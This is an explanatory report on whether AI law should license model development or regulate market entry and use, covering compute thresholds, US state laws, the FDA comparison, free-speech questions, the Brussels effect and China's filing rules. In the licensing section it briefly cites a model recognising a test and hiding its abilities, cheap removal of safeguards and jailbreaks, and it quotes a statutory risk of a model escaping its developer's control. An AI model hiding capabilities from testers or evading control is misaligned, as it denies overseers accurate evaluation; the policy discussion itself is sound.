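# Regulating where AI is deployed versus where it is developed

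## Where in an AI model's life a law can apply

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can bind the companies that build models, in the places where they build them. It can also set conditions for selling and using models inside a country, whoever built them. The difference matters most for models from abroad, because a government usually has no authority over a foreign company's laboratory but does control its own market.

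An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. The weights start as random numbers. During training, computers adjust them using enormous quantities of text, images or other data until the model can write software or answer questions. Lawmakers often measure the scale of training by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. EU law presumes such a model to be among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

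### From chips to users

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of an advanced model into three stages: acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it. A finer division helps because deployment covers several different activities, and a government's power over the people involved differs between them.

Developing an AI model starts with computing power and data. A leading model needs thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and many rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. A regulator could require those companies to check who their customers are, keep records of large training jobs or meet security standards. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models once they are running, reviews earlier proposals of this kind and adds that the same companies also run finished models, so similar duties could continue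 after release. The government of the country where a data centre is located has the most power to enforce such rules. Very often that country is the United States, which has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan has a different kind of influence because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Data is harder for governments to control because developers gather it from websites all over the world and can do the copying in a country with lenient copyright law.

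During training, which can take months, the developer is the main actor. A regulator could require a risk assessment before the run starts, tests during the run, and protection of the weights against theft. The country of development is the country whose law governs the developer because the company or its training is there. Only that country can send inspectors or order the work to stop. Other governments may not know about the run.

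Once a model works, the developer's own staff often use it before anyone else does. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Their examples include writing the company's software and automating parts of AI research, in some cases with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. A regulator could require reports on such use. California already requires large developers to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A foreign government has almost no power over internal deployment, because it has no sale to regulate and no customers to hear from.

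Release takes two forms. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and customers use it over the internet through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can monitor use, add safeguards, turn away customers in a particular country or switch the service off. Anybody with enough computing power can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Downloaders can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Stanford HAI counted 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 as API releases, with unrestricted open weights the next most common form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

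A market country is one where a developer offers the model or where people use its output. It usually first gains leverage over a foreign developer when the model is released. It could require test results, documentation or safeguards before the model goes on sale. If the model is hosted, the country can keep making demands for as long as the developer wants to do business there. It loses most of that leverage over an open-weight model when the developer publishes the weights.

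Other companies then build the model into products. A software firm might turn a general model into an assistant for bank clerks, perhaps after some extra training (fine-tuning). A regulator could require the firm to test the product for its purpose and document its limits. Many such firms are local, so a national regulator can easily apply the law to them, but they did not train the model and may know little about why it behaves as it does. EU law therefore requires the original developer to give them documentation on the model's capabilities, limitations and training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. New York's law on advanced models does not cover firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as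 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The last stage is use, such as when an employer sorts job applications, a doctor drafts a letter, or a fraudster writes a fake invoice. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system professionally, and a provider is the company that develops a system or model and offers it under its own name. A regulator could ban certain uses, or require human review or notice to the people affected. The government of the place where the user lives or works can enforce these rules without the developer's cooperation, but it has far more people to watch than if it regulated developers.

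### Three kinds of rule, and what makes a licence

A development rule is a legal duty that applies to building a model (training, securing or testing it), whether or not the developer sells it. A market-access rule is a condition that a model or AI product must meet before or while a company offers it in a country, wherever the company built it. A use rule is a duty or ban that applies to what people do with AI.

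One statute can combine development and market-access rules. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its development rule requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the security of unreleased weights. It also requires a public transparency report, but only when the developer makes a new model available to a third party. This second requirement comes close to a market-access rule, although the statute's definition of "deploy" doesn't limit where the third party is.

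HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, is an example of a use rule. It would have required businesses to write impact assessments and risk management plans when they used AI in decisions that affect people's access to jobs, banking, insurance or education (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The bill also covered developers and distributors, but whether it applied depended on the decision the AI was used in.

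Any of these rules can be a licence requirement or something weaker. A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it may lawfully begin an activity. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as industries that require licences. It contrasts licensing with supervision, where an authority penalises breaches after the fact. A government could require AI licences at several stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

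A duty to report, test or publish is weaker than a licence, because the company need not wait for an official to agree that the model is safe. SB 53 consists of such duties. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, requires a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly gives names, addresses, owners and contact persons, plus whatever else the responsible office prescribes, and the developer may go ahead once it has filed.

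### The trigger of a law and its content

A law about sales can regulate more than the finished product. Every rule has a trigger (the event or fact that makes it apply) and a separate content (the conduct it requires). Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same distinction when they discuss what should bring a developer under a statute and, separately, what the statute should then require.

A developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights that authors and publishers have reserved. The European Commission's text of *Recital 106*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty regardless of where the copying for training took place. Placing a model on the EU market therefore triggers a duty that covers conduct that may have happened months earlier in California or Beijing. The stated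 reason is that no developer should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. The text itself limits this reach. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the passage on foreign training refers explicitly to the copyright policy, which is only one of two copyright-related duties. The other is to publish a summary of the training content.

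The same technique works for safety. Smith suggests that a government could require a licence only for deployment and still refuse it to a developer that had trained the model carelessly. Whether a rule is called a "development rule" or a "market-access rule" therefore depends on what triggers it, so a condition of sale is a market-access rule even if all its requirements concern training.

A law that applies only when a model enters the market cannot bind a developer that stays out of that market, and it may apply too late. If a data centre has poor security and a rival state steals the weights during training, barring the developer from selling the model later does not recover them. A government can narrow this gap by adding alternative triggers. New York's Act, for example, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. Including development extends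 a law's reach only if developers work in the jurisdiction.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a company trains a model in country A and sells access to it in country B as a hosted service. It later publishes the weights, and a firm in country C downloads them. The company has no staff, offices or servers outside A.

Country A can demand almost anything its constitution allows. It can require a licence or notice before training, inspect the data centre, set rules for internal use, or forbid the company to publish the weights. It cannot police the firm in C, so if that firm misuses the model, A can only ask C's government to act.

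Country B can set the terms on which its residents get the service. It can require test results, records of how the company trained the model, and safeguards for users in B. It can also require the company to appoint a local representative whom officials can deal with directly, as the EU does with most foreign developers of general-purpose models. If the company refuses, B can fine it or shut it out. But B has no power to enter the data centre in A or halt a training run, and it can only request cooperation on models the company doesn't release. Shutting the company out, B's main threat, also deprives B's own residents of the service. Once the weights are public, people in B can download them regardless of the terms B negotiated for the hosted version.

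Country C has full authority over the firm that downloaded the weights. It can ban particular uses, require the firm to test products it builds on the model, and give orders to cloud companies in C that run the model. It has much less power over the developer. C may pass an extraterritorial provision, a rule that binds people or companies outside its territory, declaring that offering a download to its residents counts as entering its market. EU law treats downloads this way. But a company with no income or assets in C can ignore a fine unless A's courts or government help to collect it. In practice C has to ask the developer to cooperate, and even a willing developer could not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

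Most of the world is in the position of B or C. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 5 to South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The count is imperfect because the research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors' institutions is located. Still, no plausible correction would change the distribution much. A strict rule on training in Brazil or Kenya, for example, would currently bind few if any of the companies whose models people there use.

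### Everyday and catastrophic harm

How much this matters depends on the harm a government wants to prevent. Everyday harm is a limited injury to identifiable people, such as women who lose jobs they should have had because an employer's screening software ranked them below equally qualified men. Catastrophic harm is mass death or damage on a national or global scale, such as an epidemic that begins when a group uses a model's expert advice to make and release a pathogen. AGORA's text of SB 53 sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

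The biased screening happens when the software is used, in the country where the employer recruits. Officials there can examine the software's decisions, order the employer to repeat the selection and award compensation, wherever the model came from. Compensation is no remedy for the pathogen, and the people who make it may be using weights they downloaded in another country. A hiring rule in B protects applicants there even if C has none, but B's conditions for the hosted service do not protect its residents from an epidemic that starts in C.

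## The case for licensing development

Supporters of licences for AI training want governments to act while a model is still in the laboratory, to prevent harms such as an epidemic.

Anderljung and colleagues set out this position in a 2023 paper on "frontier" models, which they define as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argue that rules on particular uses, such as AI in policing or power stations, would miss some of the worst of those risks. Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with scale, but specific skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Safeguards are unreliable because users keep finding ways round them. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023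 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Thieves can steal a model even before its developer releases it.

Supervising development is practical because few companies can train frontier models. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could make one. Ritchie makes a similar argument for Britain in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. A regulator that wants models to resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat their safeguards) can ask the companies that train them, instead of asking thousands of intermediaries that have neither the expertise nor the means to do it.

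*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that tests before release are not enough. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even if a company's own tests showed that a model was dangerous and the company never released it, somebody could still steal the weights. The article proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before development starts, which is stricter than most licensing proposals.

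Some of this evidence supports rules at release just as well as rules on training. An agency that approves a training plan has no model to test, so it is less able than a later tester to notice an unexpected skill. The risk of theft is a stronger reason to regulate training itself.

Anderljung and colleagues warned that licences could be excessive for the models of 2023. They would reserve licensing for activities where evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. Ritchie believes that models have since become powerful enough to need regulation in their own right, and cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which uncovered thousands of new security vulnerabilities. He proposes binding safety requirements, including mandatory tests before deployment. Britain relies mostly on American and Chinese models, and for these the requirements would be a condition of entering the British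 market rather than a licence to train.

### Who would have to apply

A company must know before it starts training whether it needs a licence, and at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Most proposals therefore use training compute, which the developer can estimate from its plans. For language models the usual approximation is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

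A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes one token, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The run will take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. The same model would cross the American threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters.

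California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company can therefore cross the law's computing threshold by improving a model it already has.

The training compute threshold determines how many models a regulator must deal with. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10²⁶ operations, a figure that perhaps no existing model had reached. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a handful of models now exceed it and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may train several of these models, but a regulator who must examine each one would soon have far more work than the original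 argument assumed.

### From application to revocation

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes the most detailed set of licences. It would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company in the example would have to apply. If the regulator also adopted the conditions suggested by Smith and by Anderljung and colleagues, the process would go roughly as follows.

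The company first needs a licensed data centre. ControlAI would license cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and require them to track their hardware and know their customers. This threshold is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it, and at that speed the example run would take more than 11 years.

Next, the company applies for permission to train. Since the model doesn't exist yet, officials judge the company and its plan. ControlAI would ask for detailed plans to reduce risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues suggest the company also show that it can protect the weights from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before training begins.

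Once training starts, Smith wants the developer to measure the model's abilities at regular intervals, to discover any dangerous ones before the model is finished. He also recommends controls on which employees can access the model, programmes against insider threats, and hardware that protects the weights.

Officials must make a second decision before the public can use the finished model. The evidence now includes test results and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Anderljung and colleagues also want outside experts to examine the model. Besides approving or refusing release, officials could set conditions, such as further training that makes the model more likely to reject dangerous requests before it is released.

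After release, the developer monitors what users ask and what the model answers, reports problems, and repeats the risk assessment when someone discovers a new ability. ControlAI also proposes a licence for companies that build applications on an approved model. This second licence would be automatic unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities.

If a developer breaks the rules, the regulator can revoke its license, as financial regulators can with banks. ControlAI would also let the regulator delete systems and pursue criminal charges when a developer builds a system with a prohibited capability. Revoking a license can end a hosted service, but for an open-weight model, only the decision made before release is fully effective.

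ControlAI's prohibitions would apply even to models below the compute threshold. One forbids AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Another forbids AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would outlaw the automated research that developers already do. A government could adopt the three licences without these prohibitions, which are much harder to defend as a modest extension of the rules for other dangerous industries.

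Advocates disagree about who should decide. Smith considers the US Department of Commerce, which has experience with export controls on AI hardware; the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have expertise in supercomputing and nuclear secrets; and a new agency. He thinks a regulator's speed may matter most. ControlAI would turn national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, into independent regulators. Ritchie prefers to keep Britain's institute separate from a new regulator and limit the information they share, because companies may stop sharing their concerns with an adviser that can punish them.

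### Why drug approval transfers poorly

Many proposals for AI licences refer to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* and call the FDA's method "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step.

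A drug company needs the FDA's clearance even to study a drug in people. It tests basic toxicity first, usually in healthy volunteers, and then safety and effectiveness in patients. It submits the results in a large dossier, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can demand further studies, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market. Because the FDA can refuse approval, companies do more testing than they otherwise would. They also have reason to keep the agency's trust, since much of their profit depends on drugs they haven't yet submitted.

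Drug approval works partly because a molecule is the same in every patient, which lets the FDA combine evidence from thousands of people. An AI model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs its own approval. The company that makes the change may also lack the information about the model needed to test it properly.

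The tests themselves are a bigger problem. Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, and they can measure the damage and have the statistics to estimate how often it will happen. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Experts can list some of the possible events but can't attach probabilities to them, and they may not have imagined others. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

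Enforcement depends on having enough inspectors and information. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is nothing similar for AI. Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises. Five years after the agency approved new drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

The risk that someone will steal an unreleased AI model strengthens the case for licensing development. A thief can copy the model's file and run it, whereas hardly anyone would try to steal a drug that failed its trials and use it for something else. Carpenter and Ezell say this raises the question of whether companies should need approval for large training runs or data centres, well before any release.

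Carpenter and Ezell regard weak enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but don't consider them permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over products already on sale, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only from 1962. A similar path for AI would start with reporting duties and add approval once regulators had learned what to test. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to apply what was learned from it. For now, a licence that depends on security against theft, which an inspector can check, is easier to justify than one that requires a developer to prove that its model could never cause a catastrophe.

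### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have taken only the first of those steps. California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, is much narrower and relies on transparency for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Under SB 53, each large developer decides which thresholds indicate a catastrophic risk and publishes them in its safety framework. The state has no power to reject the framework before training or release. According to AGORA's text, the law does require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, including a large developer's violations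 of its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its main terms are in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an amending bill that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The disclosure statement it requires only registers a developer. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, have to file the statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

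In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, SB 315, and added a requirement that developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its duties, but the company doesn't need the auditor's permission to train its next model.

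The three laws are less clear about foreign developers than domestic ones. SB 53 does not say where a developer must have trained its model. Read literally, it could bind a Beijing company that has never had a customer in California, though a court might well refuse to apply it that broadly. New York's Act requires a link to the state, so it covers a foreign developer that offers its model to New Yorkers, but not one that trains and uses its model entirely abroad.

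Crowell & Moring conclude that all three laws, including Illinois's, cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That is plausibly how officials will apply them, but California's statute contains no such test. The difference could matter in court. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's explicit limit could protect its law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can burden trade beyond their borders.

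### Surveillance, moving thresholds and large firms

Any licensing system needs a way to find companies that train without permission. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says this would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to the institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Carpenter and Ezell offer a partial answer. Frontier training needs so many chips and so much electricity and money that it happens in large data centres, where companies that rent out computers may notice it. Regulators could monitor those sites and leave ordinary computers alone.

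How intrusive monitoring becomes depends on the threshold. A system that monitors only the largest data centres is compatible with most people's privacy, whereas ControlAI's limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would include many modest ones. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to train equally capable models. A regulator then has to monitor more sites, including smaller ones, or accept that it will miss some dangerous models.

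For the same reason, any fixed number goes out of date. It can also miss models whose abilities don't come from a huge training run. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but MultiState notes that the final version leaves them out.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, although only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Direct tests of ability might identify dangerous models better than compute does, but nobody can test a model before training it, so a company could not know in advance whether the law would apply. A sensible law might use compute to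 decide who needs a training licence, and test results to decide which finished models need further approval.

Licensing might benefit large companies. Smith warns that complicated rules could secure the dominance of a few powerful firms, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would be among the first to hold licences. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies to help smaller organisations with the cost of compliance, and waiting periods before former officials may work for companies they regulated.

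A high licensing threshold probably protects small firms better than subsidies do. Start-ups below it need no licence, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford the paperwork. The risk to small firms grows if the threshold stays fixed while training becomes cheaper, because newcomers would then need licences for models that the leading companies surpassed years earlier.

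### Relocation and political control

A developer can avoid a training licence by training in another country. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries whose rules cost less to comply with to attract laboratories and data centres. They consider common international standards far more important for AI than for medicine because a model's harm can spread so widely. Thierer doubts that China in particular would follow the same rules.

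The history of drug regulation gives some reason to hope that weaker rules abroad won't drag down a country's standards. European countries long had weaker approval standards than the United States, but they moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. But a drug company that wants American customers must satisfy the FDA wherever it does its research, so it can't avoid the rules by moving its laboratory abroad. A licence that applies only to training wouldn't bind AI companies that moved their training abroad. Governments could keep some hold over these companies by also making proof of safe training a condition of sale.

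The power to refuse permission also lets politicians punish companies they dislike. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current arrangements as a "de facto" licensing system. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework behind it, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments. In June, the US government also blocked foreigners' access to an Anthropic model already on the market.

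Supporters of licensing can reply that all this happened without a licensing statute, so declining to pass one offers little protection. A statute could list the grounds for refusal, set deadlines and allow appeals to a court. It could also give the decision to an independent body, as ControlAI proposes. These safeguards would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a licensing law lets officials stop a company's work, and California's reporting duties do not.

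### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, licences may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require speakers to get permission before publishing. If a model's weights count as speech, a law that requires a licence to release them may be one of those rules.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. By contrast, an essay in the online legal publication Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity.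 On that view, rules about them face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary.

A model's answers are a separate matter from its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can express an opinion about the Beatles that its user and everyone at OpenAI reject. Such an answer is hard to see as a message from one person to another. The essay accepts that some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

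The two most recent papers are cautious. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) believes that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

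In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor must decide quickly, obtain a prompt ruling from a court and bear the burden of proof. Under the same rules, an AI agency could not leave an application unanswered, and to refuse one it would have to persuade a judge that releasing that particular model was dangerous, which would often be difficult with today's tests. A duty to protect model weights from theft during training should be easier to defend, since it doesn't stop a developer from publishing anything.

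## The case for controlling entry to the market

Supporters of market-access rules argue that a developer can avoid a training licence by moving its laboratory abroad, but must still follow a country's rules to sell there. Governments have well-established authority over what companies sell on their territory, and already use it to regulate cars, toys and medicines from factories their inspectors may never visit. A government can hold domestic and foreign models to the same standard, so local companies don't lose business to rivals that face looser rules abroad. A rule that applies when a company sells a model can also cover how the company trained it, so a government can use access to its customers to influence laboratories abroad.

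How much influence it gains depends on what the market is worth to the developer.

### Comply, split or withdraw

According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a company facing a new condition of sale must decide whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it must also decide whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a different version for the rest of the world.

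Suppose a company in country A earns $500 million a year from customers in country B. Serving them costs $350 million, so the profit (P) is $150 million. B now requires safety tests and records of training data, and compliance (C) costs $40 million a year. If the company sold the compliant version in other countries too, a few customers there would leave because the model refuses more requests, and it would lose $10 million (L). Keeping a separate version for B, with its own engineers and updates, would cost $60 million (S). The company can then compare three results:

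- comply worldwide: P − C − L
- keep two versions: P − C − S
- withdraw: 0

The table applies these formulas to invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | P | C | L | S | Comply worldwide | Two versions | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large market, safety rule | 150 | 40 | 10 | 60 | **100** | 50 | 0 |
| Large market, political censorship | 150 | 40 | 400 | 60 | −290 | **50** | 0 |
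| Small market, safety rule | 15 | 40 | 10 | 60 | −35 | −85 | **0** |

In the first case, the company sells the compliant model everywhere because making a second version would cost more than the sales it would lose by offering only one. In the second case, customers elsewhere would stop using a model that avoided politics, so the company censors only the version it sells in B. When the small country imposes the same safety rule as the large one, the company stops selling the model there.

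The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A developer can switch on a filter for users in one country fairly cheaply. But if a rule concerns training data, the developer may have to train a second model from the beginning, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". Conditions of sale about training are therefore more likely than conditions about the model's answers to change what people in other countries get. Safety tests required in B can also benefit people elsewhere at little extra cost, because a company that has tested a model for B has little reason to build an untested one for everyone else.

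The calculation leaves out strategic motives. A company may leave a profitable market to discourage other governments from copying the rule, or stay at a loss to keep a rival out. It can also hold back a single product, as Apple did when it delayed its new Siri AI in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law (Apple, 2026).

### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford called the outcome in the table's first row the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper and later a book. The EU has a large market and strict rules, and multinational companies often find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call this the *de facto* effect. A *de jure* effect occurs when other governments write similar laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had both effects.

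Siegmann and Anderljung list five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely, and most of them correspond to a term in the calculation. A large market raises P. Regulators who write clear rules lower C, and they can also punish companies that ignore those rules. If customers don't much mind the changes, P stays high and L stays low. If keeping two versions is expensive, the company is less likely to split its product. The remaining condition is that the EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in some respect, since otherwise companies would have nothing to change.

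On this basis, they predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, would change products abroad. They thought this was most likely for some uses the Act calls "high-risk", such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring, because companies tend to build for one region, and for labels telling people they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can easily show these only to Europeans. Large general models might also change if developers wanted products built on them to satisfy EU law by default.

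There is little evidence on whether companies have applied the EU AI Act's requirements worldwide. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) repeats the theory that they do so because they standardise on the strictest regime, but it does not measure whether this happens. The EU also reset key deadlines in the Act in 2026, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, so there is less experience to judge by.

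There is more evidence for the de jure effect, though it is hard to interpret. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that the AI Act is influencing governments much as the GDPR did. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security like the EU's recur in other countries' frameworks. But governments facing the same problem may write similar laws without copying each other, as Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge. Copying a law also doesn't guarantee results. More than a dozen countries adopted rules like the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which had led to little litigation even in Europe.

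Some scholars object to the Brussels effect even where it works. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that Bradford's theory began as a description of how rules spread and became a claim that Europe's rules deserve to spread. If a company follows EU law in Kenya to save money, that does not show the law is right for Kenyans, who had no vote on it. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* add that such rules may not suit the economies or social norms of poorer countries, whose governments may be unable to enforce them.

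### China's filing system

Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to have less influence of this kind, because companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market. So far, they have been right about China's rules on generative AI.

Seven Chinese government departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to AGORA's translation, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes this as an exclusion for research and internal use. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore train a dangerous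 model, or sell one only to foreigners, without filing anything under these rules.

In China, AI services offered to the public need a security assessment and a filing if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly fits this, while a tool that summarises patents probably does not. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, describe a "dual filing", in which the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office.

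China's rules cover much more than the finished service. Providers must use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must write clear instructions for the people who label data and check samples of their work. Providers must also explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works if inspectors ask. They must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism. According to an essay in Lawfare, the demands on the inputs to production distinguish this system from China's older controls on films, games and telecommunications.

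In practice, China's filing system works more like a licence than like New York's disclosure statement, which a developer submits before going ahead. Apple's AI features for the iPhone stayed off the Chinese market for nearly two years. When a software fault briefly let some users there switch them on, Apple told China Daily that they remained unavailable pending regulatory approval (Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*).

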